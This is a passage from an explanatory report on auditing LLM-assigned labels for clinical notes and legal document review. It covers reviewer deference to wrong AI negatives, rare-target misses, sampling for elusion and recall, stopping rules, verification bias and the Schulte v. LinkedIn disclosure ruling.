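Fox and colleagues tried rewording the judges' instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompts automatically, but the judges still couldn't detect omissions well enough to be useful. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note did help. The better of two versions of this method flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the correct ones.

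The hospital could give its staff a similar list. The form could have them look in the note for a low iron or vitamin B12 result, a prescription for either, or a past diagnosis of anaemia, instead of judging whether the "no" is right. These items only show staff where to look. A prescription, for example, doesn't prove a diagnosis, and the multiple-sclerosis researchers counted inferring a symptom from a drug as one of GPT-5.2's errors.

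Software can also show the reviewer the passages that come closest to supporting a "yes". *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for finding skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. It searches each patient's notes by keyword and by meaning, then shows the reviewer a recommendation with the excerpts behind it. But the model and the reviewer depend on the same search, so if it misses the decisive sentence, the model predicts "no" and the reviewer sees only excerpts that seem to support that prediction.

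In literature screening, an exclusion can be easier to check than an inclusion, because failing a single criterion is enough to exclude a paper. If the model gives its reasons for each criterion, a reader can confirm an exclusion from one passage, such as one showing that the patients were children. To confirm an inclusion, the reader has to check every criterion.

The review form can discourage corrections by making them more work than accepting the AI's answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for carbon emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught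 more errors. If the hospital's staff can accept a "no" with one click but have to copy out a passage and enter a diagnosis code to change it, they will probably accept more wrong negatives. Asking for a short reason whether they accept or change the answer would even out the effort.

### What reviewers do when they can see the label

The closest experiment to showing a reviewer a wrong "no" used X-rays instead of text. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists whether 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up scan. The radiologists read the same images four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with supposed AI results the researchers had made up. For four images of lung cancer, the made-up result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between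 20.7% and 33.0% with the made-up results. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only five radiologists and four such images. An older study of mammograms found something similar. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it caught the cancer, compared with 46% of readers working without it.

Experience only partly helps reviewers catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

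It is less clear whether a wrong "no" misleads people more than a wrong "yes". *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance because it gives them nothing to respond to. It calls this "AI omission trust" but reports no measurements of it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared the two kinds of error in a simulated medical task with non-experts, and found no evidence that participants followed the AI more or less when its errors were wrong "no"s.

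Two experiments with text seem to have conflicting results. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether an LLM's suggestions helped people label quotes from community conversations. The study was pre-registered and collected 7,000 annotations from 350 annotators. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

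When annotators worked alone, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see its choices, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The number of quotes given one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, so a team that measures a model against reviewed labels may greatly overestimate its performance. However, the themes were open to interpretation, and the interface listed only the labels GPT-4 had chosen, so the overlap shows how readily people accept a suggested "yes" but not how often they overlook a label the model left out.

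Lu and colleagues found that using the LLM system improved reviewers' accuracy. Two pairs of reviewers, none of them dermatologists, judged whether each of 160 patients had had a skin reaction. One pair used the system and the other did not. A specialist's own review was the reference standard.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
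| Agreement within the pair (Cohen's kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Two people accepting the same suggestions could account for some of the rise in kappa, but not for their closer agreement with the specialist. Chance differences in skill might explain that, because each condition had only two reviewers. The time saved is also uncertain, because the reviewers estimated it themselves and the paper describes it both as about half and as a drop from 15 minutes to 10 per patient, which is a third. Neither this study nor Schroeder and colleagues' timed "yes" and "no" labels separately.

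The skin-reaction results also suggest that the assisted reviewers caught roughly half of the model's wrong negatives. The model alone missed 18% of cases (a sensitivity of 0.82) on a separate set of 100 patients, while the assisted reviewers missed 9% on theirs. The estimate assumes that the two sets were comparable and that the reviewers kept all the model's correct "yes" answers. Half is well below 80%, even though the assisted reviewers did better overall than people working alone.

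Having people judge before they see the label can reduce deference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements and saw an AI assessment either before or after making their own. They were less accurate when a wrong assessment came first. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's answer only after committing to theirs. The hospital could do the same and show the closest passages only where the two answers differ, but readers would still have to search every note unaided.

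Hiding the label achieves nothing if the queue contains only predicted negatives and the staff know it, so the queue needs some predicted positives too. Suppose the hospital adds 300 of these, chosen at random, to the 3,000 notes in the bottom band. Reading the extra notes takes 12.5 hours and should also turn up about 29 false positives. The share of notes in the queue with the diagnosis rises from 3% to 11%, which may also help.

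### Rare misses are easier to overlook

Psychologists have known for decades that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including simulated baggage screening and medical images. Miss rates in such experiments can rise from 10% to 30–40% just because targets become less common. Searchers can still tell targets from other things about as well, but they become more inclined to answer "absent". Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most of these misses to lapses of attention.

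In the hospital's ranked queue, 45% of the notes in the top band are misses, compared with 3% in the bottom band. If the effect carries over to reading notes, staff will catch the smallest share of misses in the bottom band, where misses are rarest, and a catch rate measured in the top band will overstate the rate in the other bands.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to checking clinical notes. The effect was stronger when searchers were told after every answer whether they were right, but people who check clinical notes seldom find out. In some experiments without feedback, the effect disappeared or reversed. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published.

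Screeners of research papers can do well even when relevant papers are very rare. For the literature review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, an online group of screeners called the Cochrane Crowd checked 10,198 records, of which 123 proved eligible. The crowd found 109 of them, or 89%. It marked 695 records as possibly relevant, so the screeners were evidently willing to say "yes" when in doubt.

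More readers don't help if most of them make the same mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. Where 10% of the images were positive, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of up to seven students missed even more. If each reader has a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

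p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.40, for example, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A team looking for rare misses should therefore let any reader change a "no" to "yes", or send the note to someone else, instead of taking a vote.

A better-supported remedy is to add cases with known answers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into every 250 ordinary ones, and pointing out the T afterwards, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without a noticeable increase in false alarms. Airports use a similar method, in which software projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. In earlier experiments, forcing people to wait before answering or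 recording them on video did not remove the low-prevalence effect.

The seeded cases have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for two letters, the benefit of seeding for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the seeded displays. So the hospital should seed its queue with misses that staff found earlier, including notes that mention anaemia only indirectly. Predicted positives mixed in to hide the labels may help less, because they contain the kind of evidence that the model already detects.

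Staff would need about 230 seeded notes and ten extra hours of reading to raise the share of positives in the bottom band from 3% to 10%. Raising it to half would take about 2,800 notes and nearly double the work. Seeding only the test cases that come with feedback would take less work. Epping and colleagues tried this on a commercial platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the ordinary images were positive. Workers missed fewer of those positives when half of the test images were positive than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

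The hospital can also use seeded notes to measure its own catch rate. If staff catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

### When the human label is the wrong one

All these catch rates assume that somebody knows which labels are wrong. Bains and colleagues reread every discharge summary where GPT-4 and the human readers had disagreed about a laceration repair. Of GPT-4's 37 apparent misses, 23 turned out to be human errors, as did 7 of its 31 apparent false positives. They also reread the 126 summaries that both had labelled "yes" and found that 13 of those labels were wrong. In a sample of 126 that both had labelled "no", they found no mistakes.

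The human readers had given 163 "yes" labels, of which 36 were wrong. In most of those cases, the patient's cut had been repaired at another hospital or on an earlier visit, or had no recorded repair. After all the corrections, GPT-4's sensitivity rises from 77% to 90% and its NPV from 94% to 98%, while its PPV falls from 80% to 76%. A hospital relying on the original labels would have thought GPT-4's "no" labels were wrong more than twice as often as they were. However, the readers knew which label was GPT-4's when they reread the summaries, so they may have deferred to it in some cases.

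In the multiple-sclerosis study, people made the opposite kind of error. They overlooked 45 symptoms, perhaps because each reader had to keep 17 categories in mind through a long note. These symptoms were first counted as GPT-5.2's false positives but looked valid on a second reading. The two readers had disagreed on 165 of 1,700 labels. One of them, a senior neurologist, settled the disagreements and decided against his own first answer in 72 cases. The researchers reread only the apparent false positives, so the rereading could only make GPT-5.2 appear better, and it did not show how many of the model's 22 apparent misses were human errors.

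A reviewer who changes a "no" to "yes" may introduce an error. The hospital can guard against this by sending disagreements, whether the reviewer changed a "no" to "yes" or a "yes" to "no", to another reader without saying which label came from the model.

### What the hospital finds with imperfect reviewers

The table below shows the results if staff read the predicted negatives from the highest score down, catch 80% of the misses they read, and wrongly change 2% of the correct "no" labels. It uses the calibrated scores from the previous section. The last column shows the result if staff catch only half of the misses, as the reviewers of skin reactions may have done.

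| Negatives read | Misses among them | Misses caught at 80% | False positives added | Sensitivity, perfect review | Sensitivity at 80% | Sensitivity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (100 hours) | 850 | 680 | 31 | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| 2,700 (cutoff 0.2) | 925 | 740 | 36 | 93% | 89% | 82% |
| 3,900 (cutoff 0.1) | 1,105 | 884 | 56 | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| All 6,900 | 1,200 | 960 | 114 | 100% | 94% | 85% |

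In 100 hours, reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong negatives they read find 170 fewer patients than perfect reviewers would, and each patient they find takes 8.8 minutes of reading instead of 7.1. Imperfect review has a larger effect on the recall target. Perfect reviewers could find 95% of all patients with the diagnosis by reading 3,200 notes, but reviewers who catch 80% can't reach that target even if they read every predicted negative once.

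A low catch rate can also change whether staff should read the predicted negatives or the predicted positives first. Without scores, staff would catch about 334 of the 417 misses in 2,400 random negatives, which is still more than the 232 false positives in 2,400 positives. But if staff catch nearly all of the false positives and fewer than about 56% of the misses, they correct more errors by reading the positives.

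A second reader can catch some of the papers the first one missed. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single readers of abstracts missed 13% of the relevant papers and pairs missed 3%. If either member of a pair could keep a paper in, the second reader caught about four fifths of what the first had missed. An earlier review, cited in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, found that single readers missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0 to 58%.

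Rereading higher-scoring notes can find more misses than reading lower-scoring ones for the first time. Suppose the hospital's staff have read all 3,900 negatives that score 0.1 or more. About 2,960 of those notes still have a "no", and 221 of them are misses. A second reader who caught 80% of these misses would find 177 more patients. Reading the 3,000 unread notes in the bottom band would take about the same time and find 76. The second reader will probably catch less than 80%, since a careful person has already overlooked these misses, but rereading is still the better use of time if it catches more than about a third of them.

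## Sampling the negatives that nobody reviewed

Suppose the hospital's staff stop reading at a score of 0.1 and accept the other 3,000 "no" labels without reading the notes. In the example, 95 of those patients have the diagnosis, but a real hospital would have to estimate that number from an audit sample of those notes.

### What a random sample can establish

If staff read 300 of the 3,000 notes and find 10 missed patients, their best estimate of the false omission rate is 10 / 300, or 3.3%. That implies about 100 missed patients in all 3,000 notes. A different sample of 300 notes might have contained 6 missed patients or 14, so the estimate needs a confidence interval.

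The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes error rates that would make the result very unlikely. If the true rate were at the upper end of the interval, a sample of 300 would contain 10 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, the sample would contain 10 or more misses only 2.5% of the time.

| Notes read | Staff time | Misses found | Estimated rate | Exact 95% interval | Missed patients in the pile |
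|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 hours | 3 | 3.0% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 19 to 256 |
| 300 | 12.5 hours | 10 | 3.3% | 1.6% to 6.0% | 48 to 181 |
| 1,000 | 42 hours | 32 | 3.2% | 2.2% to 4.5% | 66 to 135 |

These intervals assume the pile is much larger than the sample. In the last row, staff read a third of the pile, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

A sample may also contain no misses. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, applies the rule to legal searches. A sample of 150 documents without a miss gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, and 300 give the same confidence that it is below 1%. In the hospital's pile,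 an error rate of 1% would still mean 30 missed patients.

The rule gives the smallest sample that could support a claim, and a team that plans for that sample will often find a miss and be unable to make the claim, even when it is true. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, half the tolerated 1%, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of containing at least one miss.

To estimate a rate to within a chosen margin, a team needs about

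n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

This gives the familiar sample size of 385 when p is 50%, the most cautious guess, and the margin is 5 percentage points. That margin is too wide for an error rate near 3%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which have a margin of 2 points. In a million unread documents, 2 points is 20,000 documents. To measure its own error rate to within 1 point, the hospital would need to sample about 1,190 notes, or 850 after allowing for the small size of the pile.

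All of this assumes that the readers make no mistakes. If they catch 80% of misses and wrongly change 2% of correct labels, as in the previous section, they would report about 14 misses in the 300 notes, only 8 of them real. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers first judge the sample without seeing the original labels, then see the labels and recheck every disagreement, logging any answer they change. The second look should remove many false alarms, but it also gives readers a chance to defer to the model.

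### A low elusion rate can hide poor recall

Lawyers call the false omission rate "elusion" and often use a low value as evidence that a search was thorough. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant. A model labels 2,000 documents as relevant, and 600 of them are. The other 400 relevant documents are among its 98,000 predicted negatives. Elusion is 400 / 98,000, or about 0.4%, but recall is only 60%.

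The two figures have different denominators, so the link between them depends on how many predicted negatives there are for each relevant document:

1 − recall = elusion × (predicted negatives / relevant documents)

Here there are 98 predicted negatives for every relevant document, so an elusion of 0.41% means that the model missed 40% of the relevant documents. A model that labeled every document negative would have an elusion of only 1%. Elusion is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence.

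A small audit would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 300 of the 98,000 negatives would contain no relevant document 29% of the time. The rule of three would then put elusion below 1%, which still allows for up to 980 misses and a recall as low as 38%.

Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) ran an audit with this weakness in *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*. GPT-4 screened 43,142 records for a review of policies on the opioid crisis and excluded 41,413. Two people read a random sample of 100 exclusions and found no mistakes. The paper reports a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 4% for the error rate, but concludes that fewer than 1% of the exclusions were wrong. Supporting that conclusion would have required a sample of about 300 exclusions with no mistakes.

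People kept 608 of the records that GPT-4 had let through. If the error rate among its exclusions were at the top of the interval, GPT-4 would have excluded about 1,500 other relevant records, and its recall would be 28%. Even an error rate of 1% would mean 414 misses and a recall of 59%. An earlier test on 150 exclusions had found one mistake, so the true error rate may well be low, but neither sample was large enough to show that recall was good.

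Rubinstein and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a false omission rate of up to 10%. Only about 1.4% of the records seem to have been relevant, so a model that excluded everything would have met that limit. The team acknowledges that its error rate may be unacceptable for reviews that need every eligible study.

Starting from a recall target would have been better. With 608 relevant records already found, recall of at least 90% means no more than 68 misses, or 0.16% of the exclusions. Showing that would require checking a sample of about 1,840 exclusions and finding no relevant records. At the paper's estimate of 20 seconds per record, one person could do this in about ten hours, compared with 230 hours for all the exclusions.

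### Estimating recall from two samples

Recall needs an estimate of how many relevant documents the model found as well as how many it missed. A team can sample both piles and combine the results:

recall = (predicted positives × PPV) / (predicted positives × PPV + predicted negatives × elusion)

Suppose the team in the example reads 500 of the 2,000 positives and finds 150 relevant, then reads 1,500 of the 98,000 negatives and finds 6. The team would estimate that the model found 600 relevant documents and missed 392, for a recall of 60%. But the exact interval for 6 in 1,500 runs from 0.15% to 0.87%, or from 144 to 851 missed documents. So after the team has read 2,000 documents, recall could still be between 41% and 81%, even if the figure of 600 is exactly right.

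Ahmadia and colleagues get a similar range, 41% to 83%, for a sample of 1,500 negatives from a collection of 500,000 documents, 2% of which are relevant. Their calculation treats the total number of relevant documents as known, although it is an estimate from an earlier sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A team can instead draw one random sample from the whole collection, including both predicted positives and predicted negatives. The margin of error for recall depends on how many relevant documents the sample contains. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents. At the hospital's 40% prevalence, that takes a sample of about 960 notes. At 1% prevalence, as Yang and colleagues point out, it takes about 38,500 documents, more than many teams could review.

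An elusion sample usually covers only unread documents, so it also misses any relevant document that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
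| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that trusted its reviewers and sampled only the unread documents would estimate recall at 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

The reviewers in this example are unusually careless, but ACEDS also cites a real case. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample from an older kind of review software contained no relevant documents, which implied 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier labels, recall was 64%. Some of the missed documents had reached human reviewers, who marked them irrelevant.

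The hospital has the same problem. At the 80% catch rate assumed earlier, 221 missed patients remain among the notes its staff have read and 95 among the unread ones. An audit of only the unread notes would therefore leave out 70% of the missed patients.

The ACEDS article is by an adviser to plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on the other side's search. The Ahmadia article has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells review software mostly to the parties doing the searching. Both articles recommend sampling everything the team reviewed, including documents that people read, so this advice does not depend on which side gives it.

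### Sampling by score band

A team with scores can draw a separate sample from each band, which statisticians call stratified sampling. It then has to weight the results by the size of the bands:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (notes in band × misses in sample / notes sampled)

Suppose the hospital stops reading at a cutoff of 0.2, leaving 1,200 unread notes that score between 0.1 and 0.2 and 3,000 that score lower. Staff then read 200 notes from each band and find 30 misses in the upper band and 6 in the lower. Scaling each band's miss rate to its size gives an estimate of 180 + 90 = 270 misses, close to the true 275. Applying the overall rate of 36 misses in 400 notes to all 4,200 would give 378, because the upper band makes up half of the sample but less than a third of the unread notes.

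Stratifying reduces the margin of error only slightly here, from 96 patients with a simple random sample of 400 to about 87. It is more useful for showing where the misses are. At 15%, the upper band is worth reopening, but the lower band may not be.

In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used a model's stated confidence to make a decision of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 screened 3,035 records for their review of heat released by cities and rejected 2,522. People checked the 25 low-confidence rejections. The team then ran the other 2,497 through the same model again, which led them to recover 25 relevant papers. They sampled 90 high-confidence and 60 medium-confidence rejections from the 2,343 records that the model had rejected twice.

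None of the 90 high-confidence records was relevant, which gave an upper bound of about 4% on the share of relevant records in that group, and the team accepted the group. Readers flagged 9 of the 60 medium-confidence records for a closer look. The full texts showed that none of the 9 belonged in the review, but the team decided that so many doubtful cases justified reopening the whole group, and recovered 12 more papers.

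The sample of 60 contained no confirmed mistakes, although the group it came from contained at least 12. This can happen because, by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 5% after 60 records without a mistake. If Li and colleagues had counted only confirmed mistakes, they would have stopped reviewing the group and missed those papers. The high-confidence group may contain misses too, because a bound of 4% allows up to 40 per 1,000 rejections.

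Altogether, the team recovered 37 papers from the 2,497 rejections. That is an elusion rate of only 1.5%, but the 37 were about 7% of the relevant papers that the original search retrieved.

### Acceptance sampling

A team that audits regularly may only need to know whether its negatives are still good enough. Factories answer similar questions with acceptance sampling. Inspectors check a random sample from each batch and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a fixed number of defects.

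*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme at a Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for traces of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia in blood and bone marrow after treatment. A neural network (not an LLM) sorts the cells in each sample, and a technologist checks and corrects the result. The scheme covers only the negative cases, because a missed cancer cell could be in any of the normal groups, among hundreds of thousands of other cells.

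The laboratory reports about 74 negative cases a month, or 444 in six months. Every month, senior staff re-examine 14 of them, chosen at random, which adds up to 84 in six months. If more than one of those 84 turns out to be positive, the laboratory investigates and may retrain the network.

The team calculated these numbers from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probabilities for sampling without replacement from a small group. If 23 of the 444 negatives (just over 5%) were wrong, a random sample of 84 would include at most one of them only 4.7% of the time. Passing the test therefore gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negatives are right.

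In the first six months, staff found one false negative among the 84, so the laboratory passed. That result is still compatible with as many as 22 false negatives among the 444. It reflects the combined performance of the network and the technologists, because a technologist had reviewed every negative before the audit.

The test is strict on a laboratory that performs fairly well. If only 9 of the 444 negatives were wrong (2%), the sample would still contain two or more of those errors 53% of the time and trigger an investigation. A larger sample with a higher number of allowed errors would distinguish good periods from bad ones more reliably, but it would take more expert time.

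Examining the individual errors can be as useful as counting them. The cells in the audit's false negative lacked CD5, a protein normally found on this kind of leukaemia cell. CD5 was also absent in 5 of the 13 cases that the network had missed and technologists had caught. A laboratory could use that pattern, which a pass or fail result would not show, to direct extra checks to similar cases.

### When a sample decides where to stop

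Teams can also use a sample to decide when to stop reading a ranked queue. Yang and colleagues distinguish sample-based rules from heuristic ones, which use only the labels that reviewers produce as they work. Under a heuristic rule, a team might stop when the last few batches contain hardly any positives. This requires no extra review, but the team can't tell from a low yield how many positives remain, only that the next one will take a lot of reviewing to find.

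Many teams estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) prove in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that the average recall under this rule is below the target. The estimate fluctuates around the true recall, so repeated checks give it many chances to reach the target by luck. In their simplest example, a team with a 50% target and a random sample of 10 relevant documents stops when its reviewers have come across 5 of them. The average recall at that point is about 45%.

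Repeating an audit until it passes has the same flaw. If a pile that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing on each new sample, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five samples.

A valid rule sets the condition for stopping in advance. In one method that Lewis and colleagues endorse, a team draws random documents until it has 10 relevant ones, hides them from the review software, and reads down the queue until all 10 have turned up again. If recall were 70% at some point, the chance that all 10 had appeared by then would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Finding all 10 therefore gives about 97% confidence that recall is at least 70%.

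But the tenth document may be far down the queue. On average, the team reads until recall is 10/11, or 91%, although it needed only 70%. With 50 hidden documents, by the same reasoning, the team can stop after finding 41, at an average recall of 80%. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all the situations they examined, because the team reads less of the queue.

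To find 50 missed patients, the hospital would have to read about 290 random predicted negatives, which would take 12 hours. Staff could then read down the ranked queue until they reached 41 of those 50 patients. They would have 95% confidence that at least 70% of all the missed patients were above that point, whether or not the scores were calibrated. The number of those patients they found would still depend on their catch rate.

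### Why reviewed cases give a misleading picture

A hospital that never audits its unread notes may measure the model's performance using only the notes its staff reviewed. The results will have verification bias, the distortion that arises when the chance of checking a case depends on the model's output. The table shows what the hospital would calculate if its reviewers made no mistakes.

| | All 10,000 notes | Only predicted positives reviewed | Positives and negatives scoring 0.2 or more reviewed |
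|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| Specificity | 95% | 0% | 86% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| NPV | 83% | Unknown | 66% |

If staff review only the predicted positives, every patient they confirm is one the model found, so sensitivity appears perfect. Every patient they rule out is a false positive, so specificity appears to be zero. Reviewing the doubtful negatives as well still overstates sensitivity, because missed patients with low scores are not counted. It also understates specificity and NPV, because staff skip the safest negatives. Only the PPV is correct in both cases, because staff review every predicted positive.

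A random sample of the unread notes corrects the bias. Suppose staff read a random 420 of the 4,200 notes below 0.2 and count each one ten times. They would expect to find 27 or 28 misses, which represent about 275 among all 4,200 notes, so the estimated sensitivity is 2,800 / (2,800 + 925 + 275), or 70%. This works because every unread note had a known chance of selection. If staff instead pick notes that look suspicious, or use cases that doctors report because something went wrong, nobody knows how many unread notes each one represents.

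A related bias arises when reviewers see the model's answer before giving theirs. At the leukaemia laboratory, the network's sensitivity was 97% measured against the technologists' final results, but any case that both had missed counted as a correct negative. The one false negative in the audit implies about five such cases in six months. Counting them would lower the network's sensitivity by about one percentage point.

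### Schulte v. LinkedIn and the disclosure of elusion estimates

In a lawsuit, the party that runs the search holds all the documents needed to measure elusion, and its opponent sees only what it hands over. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California had to decide whether LinkedIn must share its figures. LinkedIn Premium subscribers had accused the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 search strings, leaving 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR, an LLM-based tool, would then make the final decision on whether each one was responsive, meaning that it fell within the plaintiffs' requests. People would check samples of the documents judged responsive and of those judged not responsive.

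The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's predictions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on July 1, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. An earlier order in the case required the parties only to disclose that they were using such software, which LinkedIn had done. Courts also disfavour "discovery on discovery" (demands for information about how an opponent searched its files) unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency, and the only one the plaintiffs had pointed to was the number of documents in the review.

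DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, although the plaintiffs had not challenged that use. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order does not bind other courts.

The main argument for disclosure is that, without it, the plaintiffs must show a specific gap before they can see the figures, which are the most direct evidence of a gap. ComplexDiscovery suggests that they look for missing email threads or compare the documents they receive with other sources, but this is slower and may reveal only part of what is missing. Disclosure might also have required little extra work from LinkedIn. According to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the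 results of quality checks that LinkedIn had said it was already doing.

Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) argue against disclosure in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. They say that the party holding the documents is usually best placed to choose how to search them, and that an AI tool deserves no more scrutiny than keyword searches or older software. If any general doubt were enough to obtain an audit, parties could spend much of a case arguing about the search instead of the facts. Ahmadia and colleagues add that lawyers may avoid useful tools if they fear having to reveal their prompts, which can show how they analyse the case. This concern is a good reason to protect prompts but a weak reason to withhold error rates, and the same article says that validation results are typically open to disclosure if an opponent challenges them.

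The plaintiffs would also have learned less from an elusion estimate than they may have hoped, because a sample from the 204,444 documents could not include anything the search strings had already removed. In an example from ACEDS, search terms keep 50% of the relevant documents and software then finds 70% of those, so overall recall is 35%. Judge Beeler did order the parties to discuss the search strings, and she allowed the plaintiffs to return if the parties could not agree.

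ACEDS reports that judges in other lawsuits, over Uber and insulin prices, rejected plans to test the search with an elusion sample alone and also required samples of the documents people had read. Those disputes were about older software and which test to use, whereas the *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted results that the existing order did not entitle them to.

Parties can also settle the matter by agreement. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras*, a case in the same district where both sides agreed to exchange elusion rates, validation figures and even prompts. Anyone negotiating such an agreement should ask for the size of each group of documents, the size of each sample and the number of relevant documents found in it, because an elusion rate alone is not enough to calculate the other side's recall.

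## What one-sided correction does to counts and training data

A hospital may want to count its anaemia patients as well as list them, for instance to plan how many clinic appointments they will need. Staff who check only one kind of label remove only one kind of error, so the improved list can still give a wrong total. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Labels reviewed | Patients on the list | Implied prevalence |
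|---|---|---|
| None | 3,100 | 31% |
| All predicted positives | 2,800 | 28% |
| Negatives scoring 0.2 or more | 4,025 | 40.25% |
| Negatives scoring 0.1 or more | 4,205 | 42.05% |
| All predicted negatives | 4,300 | 43% |

The true figures are 4,000 and 40%. In every row, the number of patients listed equals the true number plus the remaining false positives minus the remaining misses. Reviewing all the positives corrects 300 labels but makes the total less accurate, because false positives no longer offset any of the 1,200 misses. Reviewing all the negatives makes the total 300 too high, because the false positives remain. The cutoff of 0.2 comes close only because 300 false positives and 275 misses nearly cancel. If staff read another 1,200 notes, down to a cutoff of 0.1, they find 180 more patients, but the total becomes less accurate.

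The size of the distortion also depends on prevalence. For the rarer condition, which 5% of patients have, reviewing all the negatives gives a count of 975, almost twice the true 500. The hospital would conclude that anaemia is 4.4 times as common as the rarer condition, when it is 8 times as common. Reviewing all the positives instead gives 2,800 patients with anaemia and 350 with the rarer condition. Both counts are 30% too low, so their ratio is correct. Checking only the positives can therefore be enough to compare groups if sensitivity is the same in each.

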